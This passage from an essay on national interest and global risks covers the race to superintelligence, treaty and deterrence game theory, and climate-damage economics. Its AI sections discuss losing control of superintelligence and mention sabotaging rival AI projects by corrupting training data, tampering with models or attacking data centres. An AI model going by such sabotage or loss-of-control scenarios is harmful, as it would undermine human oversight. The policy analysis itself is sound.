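The claim about answerability has a similar problem. The Marshallese cannot vote in American or Chinese elections, but their lack of power does not entitle anyone to harm them. A trustee also has duties to its youngest clients. A child born in 2026 will be 74 in 2100, so even a government that cares only about its own citizens has to care about the second half of the century.

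### The race to superintelligence

The case for putting the nation first has recently been most influential in AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made it in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive in war as the technological lead of twenty to thirty years that the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. The coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in a ground war of 100 hours. It lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 troops and more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that a much shorter lead could be enough because superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Such a lead might even defeat nuclear deterrence, if better sensors found the enemy's submarines,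 swarms of tiny drones sabotaged its missiles and robot factories built thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained.

He then argues that China could reach superintelligence first, because it could make good enough chips, had built roughly as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and could steal the rest from badly guarded American laboratories. He also thinks a dictator with superintelligence could rule permanently, because robot soldiers and police would never rebel.

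Aschenbrenner takes the risk of losing control of AI seriously and sees it as a further reason to be ahead. He argues that with a two-year lead, the United States could spend six months making its systems safe and still be in front, but with a two-month lead it would almost certainly race on. A treaty with China seems "fanciful" to him, because any government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that a lag of months could leave it behind for good. Each side would be tempted to break the agreement and would know that the other was too.

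This is a realist argument with unusually high stakes, and its conclusion depends on the claim that a short lead would be decisive. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They also ask why China would wait while the United States acquired the means to disarm it, when states that feared such a shift have sometimes started preventive wars. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help an American dictator. Lawfare points out that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis, so he has a stake in it, though that doesn't make it false.

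Another problem with the safety argument is that a lead makes AI safer only if the leader gives up some of it to work on safety. A president who has been told that every month may decide the fate of the free world will find it hard to accept a six-month delay, and Rendall and colleagues find little sign that the present administration cares whether superintelligence would do what people want. Trying to build a lead may also make the other side speed up.

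Opponents of a moratorium on advanced AI make a simpler version of the case. They argue that if American companies are nine months ahead and stop for six while Chinese companies carry on, the lead falls to three months and the world is hardly safer. Rendall and colleagues quote President Donald Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In September 2026 the Indian newspaper Mint reported that he had asked American AI companies not to slow down, so that the United States could stay ahead of China.

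The arithmetic is right if China would carry on at the same speed. But a follower that advances partly by copying the leader, as Aschenbrenner himself expects China to, would slow down when it had less to copy. The objection also applies mainly to a pause by one country. Critics of a pause by both countries have to show that China would refuse or cheat. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, at least judging by what it says and does in public. They also note that the United States has allowed some exports of powerful Nvidia chips to China, which is hard to square with a race for survival.

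### Oil exporters and poorer countries

Action on climate change conflicts most clearly with the national interest of states that depend on selling fossil fuels. In 2024 oil supplied about three-fifths of the Saudi government's revenue and about nine-tenths of the Iraqi government's. An exporter that sold 3 billion barrels a year at $70 each would earn $210 billion. If other countries cut their oil use enough to halve the number of barrels it sells and lower the price to $50, its revenue would fall to $75 billion. It would feel this loss immediately, through unpaid salaries and cancelled subsidies, long before it saw any benefit from the cuts.

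Such a government has good reasons to obstruct climate agreements. If it expects them to succeed anyway, it also has a reason to sell more oil now, while there are still buyers. Norway also exports oil, but it can face the loss of buyers more calmly because it has about two trillion dollars saved in a national fund.

The Gulf is also one of the hottest inhabited regions on Earth, so people in its oil-exporting states may need protection from warming more than most. But the government's survival conflicts with the population's, because a monarchy that loses its oil income may fall before the heat becomes unbearable.

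The United States sells fossil fuels for strategic as well as commercial reasons. The White House wants to expand energy exports to deepen relationships with allies, reduce the influence of adversaries and project power. When Trump received the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, China agreed to buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, according to Mint. Burning that coal would produce a tiny share of the world's emissions, and China might otherwise have bought it elsewhere. But the leaders of the two largest emitters announced the sale as an achievement.

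Poorer countries have a more sympathetic case for putting their own interests first. The UN climate convention of 1992 recognises economic development and the end of poverty as their "first and overriding priorities". The average Indian emits about 2 tonnes of CO2 a year and the average American about 14, so it is difficult to tell an Indian government that its citizens have used up their share of emissions. Economic growth also protects people from the climate, so building a coal plant to power hospitals and air conditioners may save more of a country's people over the next twenty years than not building it.

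This is an argument for growth rather than for coal. Where solar power is the cheaper way to run the hospital, a state no longer has to produce the emissions to put growth first.

### How governments describe their own priorities

The Trump administration published its National Security Strategy on 4 December 2025, according to Stares's *Unpacking a Trump Twist of the National Security Strategy*. The strategy makes protecting core national interests its "sole focus" and treats other countries' affairs as America's concern "only if their activities directly threaten our interests". It describes the president's policy as "realistic without being 'realist'", though most of it is consistent with Waltz's realism.

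The White House barely mentions shared dangers in the document. It rejects "the disastrous 'climate change' and 'Net Zero' ideologies", which it says harm Europe and subsidise America's adversaries. It wants infrastructure that can withstand natural disasters, and writes that no adversary "or danger" should be able to hold America at risk. It plans to meet such dangers by making the country stronger, and gives no role to agreements to reduce them.

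The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, opens by stating that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It promises to remove regulations that slow AI companies down and to reject "radical climate dogma" in building the power plants and data centres they need. The plan also recommends research into how AI systems work and how to control them, and government tests of the most advanced systems for national security risks. It favours safety measures that would not lose the country its lead.

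China's cabinet, the State Council, used similar language in 2017. Its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan called AI "a new focus of international competition" and aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Aiming to lead an industry is much less ambitious than planning to build superintelligence first. At the summit in September, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, as Mint reported.

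Official documents are weak evidence of what governments will do, since officials write them partly to please voters and warn rivals. They are better evidence of how quickly priorities can change. In its strategy of October 2022, the Biden administration called climate change the greatest of all shared problems and "potentially existential for all nations". Three years later, the United States dismissed it as an ideology. The country still faced the same international anarchy and the same main rival, so the change came from an election rather than from anarchy.

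### Why states cooperate more than realism seems to predict

It is puzzling that states cooperate as much as they do if they have so little reason to trust one another. They deliver each other's mail, respect most borders most of the time and follow trade rules. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, though Nedal recalls that experts in the 1950s and 1960s expected 20 or 30 to have them by now.

The political scientist Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that even completely selfish states can cooperate under anarchy, because they deal with each other repeatedly and can set up institutions that expose cheating. States can also link one issue to another, as in Jenny's example of a state that faces higher tariffs on its goods if it breaks an arms agreement. Ruggie points out that after the Second World War, American leaders deliberately supported the United Nations, NATO and European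 unification, though realists advised against it at every turn.

Mearsheimer accepts that states cooperate but denies that this ends the competition between them. Rivals sign agreements when the terms roughly reflect their relative power and deal with the danger of cheating, as the superpowers did with arms control in the Cold War. States may also cooperate to attack another state, as Germany and the Soviet Union did against Poland in 1939. The great powers of Europe cooperated a great deal in the forty years before 1914 but still went to war.

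Mearsheimer regards institutions mostly as tools of the strong. He saw NATO as America's way of managing the Soviet threat, and with that threat gone he expected it either to disappear or to reconstitute itself. It had 16 members when he wrote and has 32 now. He could reply that it did change, and that Russia has since given it a purpose again, but most readers of his theory would not have expected an alliance to double in size after losing its enemy. He also attributed American enthusiasm for institutions to policymakers' hostility to realism. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, found this explanation hard to accept, and it fits poorly with his own assumption that states think strategically.

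The realist answer defends the theory but makes it less specific, because a theory that fits both arms races and arms control predicts only that cooperation will have limits, not where they are. Realism is more useful for predicting which kinds of issue make cooperation more likely. Mearsheimer quotes Charles Lipson, a scholar of institutions, as finding that self-interested states can sustain cooperation on economic matters but that the prospects are "more impoverished" in security affairs. On that view, governments should find it easier to agree about emissions than about AI, as long as they think of AI as a weapon. Aschenbrenner made the same comparison when he dismissed the idea of an AI treaty, asking how the climate treaties had gone and saying that climate change looked like a dramatically easier problem.

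## The case that national interest itself calls for restraint

Realists assume that a state cares above all about its own survival. Some writers accept this but argue that states should not compete as hard as they can, because a state that wants to survive has reason to avoid anything that might kill its citizens, including its own part in a race. Unlike Nathan Sears, they do not ask governments to change whom they protect. Thomson (2023), a former British diplomat, thinks states have a duty to their citizens to "hang tough" in a dangerous world, but also a duty not to exterminate them. He would keep talks on existential risks separate from the rest of great-power rivalry, so that rivals could keep quarrelling about everything else. In the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), the centre's head, Thomas Greminger, hopes that self-preservation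 will bring the two countries together on AI even where formal regulation fails.

Whether national interest calls for restraint depends on how badly each danger threatens a particular country and how much that country can do about it. Both factors are quite different for climate change and AI.

### Patriotism and climate change

In *Climate Change and the Nation State* (2020), Anatol Lieven asks governments to treat climate change as a threat to the nation and to justify the necessary sacrifices by appealing to national feeling instead of world citizenship. In an essay on the book, Prospect's *Why global warming needs national solutions* (2020), Lieven, who had spent much of his career writing about security, recalls reading another report on China's fortified sandbanks in the South China Sea and realising that the sea would probably cover them within a century. He compares the South China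 Sea dispute to the one over Fashoda, a village in southern Sudan that nearly led Britain and France to war in 1898. A few years later, both countries were worrying about Germany and had almost forgotten Fashoda.

Lieven compares deaths from heatwaves with deaths in wars. The European heatwave of 2003 killed some 35,000 people, more than France lost in eight years of fighting in Algeria. The Russian heatwave of 2010 killed around 55,000, about twice as many as the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan. In *Climate Change*, a 2021 brief for the Quincy Institute, he concludes that the United States should put climate spending ahead of new military programmes such as upgrading its nuclear forces. A realist can answer that China has done Americans little physical harm partly because American forces deter it. Past deaths are a poor guide to what would happen if a government stopped guarding against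 either danger.

Lieven's case for nationalism starts from how voters behave. When Western governments have asked for specific sacrifices, such as President Macron's fuel tax in France or carbon taxes in Australia and Washington State, people have voted or protested against them. Lieven thinks only national loyalty is strong and popular enough to change this. That loyalty also extends to people not yet born. At the 6 per cent discount rate that some economists use, a benefit in a hundred years is worth 339 times less than the same benefit today. Lieven finds such discounting incompatible with the idea of a nation, which joins the dead, the living and the unborn. He means a civic nationalism based on equal citizenship, like the patriotism behind Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. He also wants generals to make the argument, because American conservatives who distrust other experts still trust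 the military.

The weak point is the claim that climate change will soon threaten Western states. Seaton observes in *Painting Nationalism Green* that the direct harm will fall first on poorer countries, so Lieven has to rely on an indirect threat, mass migration, which he expects to wreck Western democracies from within. Lieven concedes in the Quincy Institute brief that the direct effects on the United States will remain manageable for the next few decades. In an interview with Roderick Kefferpütz, he says he stunned a Siberian official who was looking forward to growing oranges by telling him he would be sharing them with tens of millions of refugees.

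There is little evidence for arrivals on that scale. The World Bank's figure of up to 216 million climate migrants by 2050 counts only people who move within their own countries. Seaton also objects that Lieven treats the political backlash as automatic, when voters are reacting to ideas about migration that people deliberately spread. A government that fears migrants can also close its border, which costs less than rebuilding its energy system and does not depend on what other countries do.

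Patriotism is a much better argument for adapting to climate change than for preventing it, except where cutting emissions also has domestic benefits such as cleaner air. Lieven predicts that as seas rise "we will all become Holland", with armies maintaining the dykes. Those dykes would protect the country that built them, while the benefit of one country's emissions cuts is spread thinly across the world. Patriotism may still help a government keep its promises once other countries have made theirs, since voters who would not pay to help humanity might do so for their nation. When Kefferpütz asked whether nationalism could unite such diverse societies around the climate, Lieven replied that it may not, but that "we have to try".

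### What safety is worth to Americans alive today

Shulman and Thornley's argument in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* relies on neither patriotism nor concern for future generations. They assess nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, but not climate change, using the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, a far higher threshold than usual.

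One argument starts from Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next hundred years: 10 per cent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 per cent for one from engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83 per cent, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 17 per cent. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is 1.85 per cent per decade. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five billion of the world's nine billion people, the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

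Shulman and Thornley then propose a programme of vaccines, protective equipment, waste water monitoring for new germs, arms control and AI safety research, costing less than $400 billion over the decade. They assume it would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would cut each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that would save 181,500 American lives on average. The US Department of Transportation's lowest value for saving a life is $7 million, so the programme would be worth $1.27 trillion before discounting. The table shows this figure under other assumptions.

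| Assumptions | Value of the programme |
|---|---|
| 0.1-point cut in risk, $7 million per life, no discounting | $1,270 billion |
| The same, discounted at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |
| The same, counting only Americans alive today | $517 billion |
| 0.1-point cut, $100,000 per healthy year of life, discounted at 7% | $412 billion |
| 0.5-point cut, $11.8 million per life, discounted at 3% | $8,050 billion |

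The figure in every row exceeds the cost, though only barely in the fourth. The last row uses the assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider most reasonable, and the others use deliberately cautious ones.

The cut of 0.1 percentage points is the least certain number. Shulman and Thornley do not derive it, but ask the reader to imagine thousands of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and find it plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. Counting only living Americans, the programme breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.077 percentage points. That is easy to believe if the risk is 1.85 per cent, since the programme would have to remove only about 4 per cent of it, but not if the risk is a tenth as high and the programme would have to remove 42 per cent.

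Ord's estimate for AI contributes more than half of the total, and it is one philosopher's judgement. Replacing his 10 per cent with 0.4 per cent, the superforecasters' 2022 estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, lowers the risk per decade to about 0.85 per cent. The programme would then have to remove 9 per cent of that risk. The comparison is rough, because AI could kill 5 billion people without causing extinction, but it suggests that the result can hold even if the AI estimate alone is much too high. The nuclear figure assumes that a full-scale war would kill 5 billion people, mostly through famine after smoke blocked the sun, but some scientists doubt that the smoke would have such severe effects.

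Most of the programme does not depend on these forecasts, so a government that thinks AI takeover is nonsense should still fund most of it. Shulman and Thornley estimate that about $300 billion of the programme's $320 billion cost would go on preventing pandemics. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so the risk is around 1 per cent a year. Cutting it to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the annual cost of the pandemic measures.

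For the same reason, the calculation provides little evidence about restraint. It allows at most $10 billion for AI, all of it for research on safety and governance. It shows that the United States should spend more on making AI safe, but it doesn't show that the country should build AI more slowly, because it doesn't account for the harm of losing ground to China.

The case for paying is also stronger for large, rich countries. A country of 5 million people with American incomes would gain about $8 billion from the programme, a fiftieth of the cost, so it would do better to let the United States pay. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries share the cost. A measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone on their cautious assumptions, but worthwhile for a group of countries. The group would still have to stop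 its members from free riding.

### Three dangers of an AI race

Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would endanger the United States itself, which could be overtaken, end up in a war, or lose control of AI along with everyone else.

At most one country can win the AI race, and it may not be the United States. This would matter less if China were already racing as fast as it could, but Rendall and colleagues suspect that it is not. If they are right, an American sprint could turn China into the competitor that the United States was trying to beat. Even a successful sprint may bring little advantage, since some analysts think espionage would soon erase any lead.

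An AI race could lead to war by making crises harder to manage. Faster weapons give leaders less time to decide, and a weaker state may be tempted to let AI make nuclear launch decisions. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system, which automated part of the decision to retaliate. Officials can also count a rival's missiles but can't measure what its AI can do, and hackers may have disabled some of their own country's weapons without their knowledge. Two governments could therefore both go to war expecting to win. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a race would also raise the stakes in the dispute most likely to bring American and Chinese forces into conflict.

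A race increases the danger of losing control of AI because it takes time, money and openness away from safety research. It also leaves the decision to go ahead with a system to whoever is least careful. Suppose ten developers each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If their errors are independent, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them goes ahead.

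A determined government might accept defeat or war as ordinary risks of competition, but losing control of AI would harm the winner too, and no state would benefit if a rival lost control. Rendall and colleagues therefore conclude that a country should give its safety methods away. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A realist could easily accept sharing safety methods, since it requires neither trust nor a treaty, although some methods may also make AI more useful and so help a rival compete.

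### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the United States try to reach artificial general intelligence first through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the assumptions behind such a race are reasons not to run it.

The case for restraint starts from two assumptions behind the race to build superintelligence. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The second is that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival, as defensive realists believe. Coming second would be tolerable if superintelligence gave no such advantage, and if states did not behave as defensive realists believe, China would not be racing and the United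 States would have nobody to beat.

But if both are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to avoid this.

- China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there is no race to win.
- The United States might hide the project, but a rival could notice the buildings, electricity and chips it required.
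- China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could pause for safety.

Spying does not help either. If China can steal the results, the United States loses its lead, and if it cannot steal them, China has more reason to attack.

If AI could give one state a decisive advantage, losing control of it would also be both worse and more likely. AI powerful enough to defeat every other army could defeat its owner's too. One state could gain such an advantage only if its AI improved very suddenly, because otherwise rivals would have time to catch up or intervene. Such sudden improvement would leave researchers the least time to work out how to control the system.

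Even if the United States won the race and kept control of its AI, a handful of officials or executives would command something stronger than the rest of the country, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive. This argument is strongest against people who want to race in order to protect democracy, and it would not persuade a government that cared only about the state's power.

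Katzke and Futerman accept that a selfish state should sometimes race. In their example, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it. It also believes that if it abstains, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. On those numbers, the United States should race. But an agreement that reduced the 20 per cent to anything below 10 would reverse the decision, even if both states remained just as selfish.

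For this reason they see the situation as a trust game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* expects 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent, so even rather poor inspections would give a state enough confidence in its rival to hold back.

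That low bar depends on giving racing alone a value of 2, which makes it almost as bad as racing together. Leopold Aschenbrenner would dispute that value, because he thinks a leader with no close rival could slow down and make its AI safe. If racing alone were worth 9, each state would have to be more than 50 per cent sure that the other would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and each state would do better to race even if it trusted the other to hold back. A state that wanted dominance for its own sake, as John Mearsheimer expects of great powers, might well value racing alone that highly. The disagreement is therefore about how dangerous superintelligence would be for a country that built it without hurrying, and how much that country wants to dominate.

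Inspections can also give away military secrets, which is one reason arms control treaties are rare. Katzke and Futerman think an agreement on superintelligence would be easier to verify than most, because the largest training projects need enormous data centres that satellites can see and that have little to do with everyday uses of AI. They admit that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to do it with far less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect that developers eventually will. An agreement might therefore only delay the danger by some years.

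### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also think a race would endanger everyone, but they have little faith in voluntary agreements, because armies want the abilities a moratorium would forbid, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of working in secret. They propose that states instead deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage any AI project that pursues it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

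The threat could escalate in stages. A state would begin by spying on a rival's project. It could then secretly sabotage the project, for example by corrupting training data or bribing an insider to tamper with the model. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues expect cyberattacks to be enough in most cases. Training is unpredictable even without interference, so the victim might not know it had been attacked.

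They think AI powers are already in this situation. Nobody can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, and building one underground could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. A rival could also sabotage it during construction. A government that understood this would expect to lose its investment if it tried to get far ahead. In the trust game, sabotage lowers the payoff from racing alone, so a state that can disable its rival's machines does not need to trust its rival's intentions.

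The arrangement would still require some cooperation. Each side would have to know which actions would provoke which responses, so that it did not mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Governments would have to keep large data centres away from cities and stop terrorists and reckless regimes from acquiring large numbers of chips. They would also need to distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial use, such as running a chatbot, perhaps by allowing inspections in return for safety from attack. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the fear of sabotage would push states towards openness and verified limits, because they do not want the standoff to last for decades.

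The first difficulty is detection. Unlike a missile launch, which is visible, an AI project becomes dangerous gradually, and outsiders judge its abilities badly. A rival might also make its decisive advance by improving software in a data centre that everyone already knew about. A government that waited for proof might act too late, but acting on suspicion might destroy a harmless project and start a needless conflict.

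Sabotage might also fail. Rendall and colleagues consider it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a determined developer. A company can keep copies of its models elsewhere and repair its computers, so an attack might only delay its work. The victim would learn where its defences were weak and have a new reason to work faster and in secret.

Bombing would be more reliable, but the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looked harmless. A rival that doubts the threat will not be deterred, and if it believes the threat, a mistake could lead to nuclear war. They add that a government might take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it saw a rival's AI improving explosively. Deterrence by sabotage would then be most credible when it was most dangerous and there was least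 time to negotiate.

### What leaders would have to believe

Every version of this position assumes that leaders accept the estimates of risk and care about what happens years from now, but neither is certain. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have some experience of it. Lieven complains that the American intelligence agencies gave climate change only two of the 27 pages in their 2021 annual threat assessment.

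The value of Shulman and Thornley's programme depends on when the benefit arrives. An immediate benefit is worth $1.27 trillion. The same benefit fifty years later would be worth only $290 billion at a discount rate of 3 per cent and $43 billion at 7 per cent, both less than the programme's cost. Self-interest therefore gives a state more reason to prevent a catastrophe expected this decade than climate damage expected in the 2070s. A president who considers only the next election will discount both more steeply than economists do.

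A leader's estimate of the danger can matter more than anything an agreement offers. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a president who put the risk of losing control at 1 per cent instead of 10 per cent would hold back only if an agreement cut the chance of Chinese superintelligence from 20 per cent to below 1 per cent. Roussel and colleagues, who model an AI race mathematically, argue that self-interest could still push countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

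Warnings about the power of AI can encourage a race to build it. A leader convinced that superintelligence could defeat armies has a strong reason to race, unless they also fear that a rival would attack the project, that its builders might lose control of the AI, or that whoever commanded the AI could take over the country.

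## What each state gains by cutting emissions

A tonne of CO2 does the same damage wherever it is emitted. Suppose it does $200 of damage worldwide and one country bears 10 per cent of that. By avoiding the tonne, the country gains $20 and the rest of the world gains $180. A government that put humanity first would make every cut that cost less than $200 a tonne, while one that counted only its own citizens would stop at $20, as realists expect. People who think restraint is already in a country's national interest therefore have to show that its own gain is much larger than $20 a tonne, or that cuts are very cheap.

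### How much of the damage each country bears

Economists call the worldwide damage from one more tonne of CO2 the social cost of carbon. The part that falls on one country is its national, or domestic, cost of carbon. *National social cost of carbon* (2025) treats the national figure as the one that matters if countries stop cooperating and set carbon prices purely in their own interest. The table shows what a country gains by emitting one tonne less of CO2.

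| Damage worldwide | Country bears 1% | Country bears 10% | Country bears 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $0.50 | $5 | $10 |
| $200 | $2 | $20 | $40 |
| $1,200 | $12 | $120 | $240 |

Each row is close to a figure that economists have defended. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Lazarus, 2024) cites $51 from a US government working group's most recent estimate and $185 from an influential 2022 study. A newer estimate exceeds $1,200.

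A country's share of the damage from warming depends on its climate as well as its size. In 2018 Katharine Ricke and colleagues estimated that India bears about 21 per cent of the damage, the United States about 12 per cent and China about 6 per cent, while Canada and Russia gain slightly from warming. China emits nearly a third of the world's CO2, so on these figures most of the benefit of Chinese cuts would go to other countries. Measuring damage in money gives Tuvalu almost no weight, because its economy is so small that losing all of it would barely change the total.

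### Why climate treaties tend to be small or shallow

Countries could escape the problem by agreeing to cut together, but no world authority would enforce the agreement. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) asked which treaties could survive without outside enforcement. Such a treaty must leave no member better off leaving and no outsider better off joining.

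In a world of ten equal countries, each bears a tenth of the $200 in damage from a tonne of emissions. If cutting a tonne costs $50, no country does it alone, because it would pay $50 to gain $20. Three countries together gain $60 from every tonne, so they can agree to cut one tonne each. Each then pays $50, gains $60 from the three tonnes and ends up $10 better off. If one leaves, the remaining two together gain only $40 from each tonne and stop cutting, so the country that left loses its $10.

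A fourth country has no reason to join. It gets $60 of benefit without paying anything if it stays out, but would net only $30 if it joined, because it would pay $50 to get $80. The treaty therefore stops at three members, and the world gains $450 out of a possible $1,500.

All ten countries could threaten to abandon every cut if anyone left, but a country that left would expect the others to relent. The nine remaining members would still gain $180 from each tonne they cut for $50, so carrying out the threat would hurt them badly. Barrett also modelled a treaty as a game that countries play repeatedly, and allowed only punishments that the other countries would not prefer to call off. He again found that treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

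A treaty can attract more members if there is less to gain from it. Suppose ten countries each gain $20 from every tonne of emissions cut, whichever country cuts it. All ten would sign a treaty that required only cuts costing less than $20 per tonne, but they would make those cuts anyway. If cuts cost $150 per tonne, a treaty would need eight members before their combined gain exceeded the cost, but the world would then gain only $50 per tonne after costs.

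The model leaves out that real governments care about their reputations and bargain over many issues at once. By 1991 they had negotiated more than 140 environmental treaties, according to a UN FAO text, though the count does not show how much effect any of them had. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett judged the emission limits in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol too generous, but thought that tightening them would not help unless the treaty also made countries take part and comply. Almost every country has joined the Paris Agreement, and each chooses its own pledge, which is roughly what his theory would predict.

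### An estimate that makes cutting alone pay

Most economists who estimate climate damage compare a country's hot years with its cool ones. They subtract whatever happened to all countries in the same year, to avoid mistaking a world recession for an effect of heat. These studies find that a permanent 1°C of warming lowers output by 1 to 3 per cent. Bilal and Känzig (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, argue that the subtraction removes most of the damage from the estimate, because droughts and storms depend on the temperature of whole oceans and hit many countries at once.

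They looked instead at unexpected swings in global temperature, from causes such as El Niño, volcanic eruptions and solar cycles, and followed world output for ten years after each one. The real swings were small, so they scaled the results up to 1°C. In data on 173 countries since 1960, a 1°C rise lowers world output per person by 14 per cent after six years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 6 to 22 per cent. About half of the rise fades over that time, and after allowing for this they calculate that a permanent 1°C rise would lower output by 22 per cent. A longer record of 43 countries, going back to 1860, gives 34 per cent.

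Bilal and Känzig then put the shorter record's results into a model of economic growth. In the model, if warming reaches 3°C by 2100, world output per person is 53 per cent lower than it would have been without further warming, though not necessarily lower than today. They estimate the social cost of carbon at $1,207 per tonne, with an interval of $399 to $2,015, compared with $149 when they use local temperatures in the same model.

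An earlier paper, *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?* (2025), calculated domestic costs of carbon of $226 for the United States and $216 for the European Union, each about a sixth of its $1,367 estimate for the world. Spreading the cuts out to 2050 lowers the domestic values to $182 and $174, because later benefits count for less. The paper compared these values with an estimate of the cost of each further cut from the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group. The table shows the share of each economy that would be worth decarbonising without any treaty.

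| Climate damage counted | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 23% |
| Damage estimated from local temperature | 30% | 32% |
| Damage estimated from global temperature | 86% | 84% |

The European column is less reliable because it uses American costs. If the bottom row is right, the United States would gain by cutting most of its emissions whatever China does, so it is not in a prisoner's dilemma over them. A country that bears 1 per cent of the damage would still gain only about $14 per tonne, which gives it a strong incentive to free ride. Cuts that cost between about $200 and $1,367 per tonne would benefit the world, but neither the United States nor the European Union would gain by making them alone.

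The result for the United States is also weaker towards the bottom of the confidence interval. If the social cost of carbon were $399 and the American share stayed the same, the United States would gain about $53 per tonne from cuts spread over the years to 2050, enough to justify decarbonising roughly 40 per cent of the economy.

### What the critics dispute

Bilal and Känzig calculate that world output per person would be more than 20 per cent higher today if the world had not warmed since 1960. They argue that the losses went unnoticed because they came in small steps, hidden by ordinary economic ups and downs.

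Curtin and Burgess reran Bilal and Känzig's analysis in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship* (2026) and found it fragile. Their main objection, as Curtin summarizes it, is that Bilal and Känzig assume 0.1°C of slow warming does the same harm as 0.1°C from El Niño. But El Niño also shifts rain and drought around the world, so the harm may come from those shifts rather than the extra heat. Curtin says the results from the shorter record depend on El Niño, whereas Bilal and Känzig report similar results when they exclude it. He finds the longer record more robust, but it leaves out many of the countries most sensitive to climate.

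Curtin and Burgess also argue that no method can extract a reliable figure from past data, because the effect of climate differs between countries and changes as they grow richer. El Salvador and Iraq, for example, have the same average temperature, but El Salvador's economy depends mainly on services and Iraq's on oil. They do not deny that emissions do harm.

Roger Pielke, who has long criticised alarming climate research, goes further in *Cargo Cult Climate Economics*, arguing that comparing a climate index with GDP cannot produce meaningful results. He also objects that researchers do not get the $1,200 figure when they use local temperatures. This objection is weak because Bilal and Känzig report that result themselves and offer an explanation. The doubt about El Niño is more serious because it concerns whether they measured the effect of warming at all.

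### The retraction of a famous estimate

In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany, estimated in *Nature* that climate change would cost the world $38 trillion a year by 2049. They expected climate change to leave incomes 19 per cent lower within 26 years than they would otherwise have been, almost regardless of future emissions. The NGFS, a network of central banks, used their work in its scenarios for testing how banks would cope with climate change.

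Their projection for 2100, a loss of 62 per cent, was about three times as large as similar estimates. Critics found that much of it came from faulty data on Uzbekistan for 1995 to 1999. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss fell to 23 per cent, as Woodward and Ballard (2025) report in *Climate Change Study Predicting Dire Economic Damage Is Retracted*. Another critic, Christof Schötz, argued that the researchers had treated regions with linked economies as independent, which made the results look more certain than they were.

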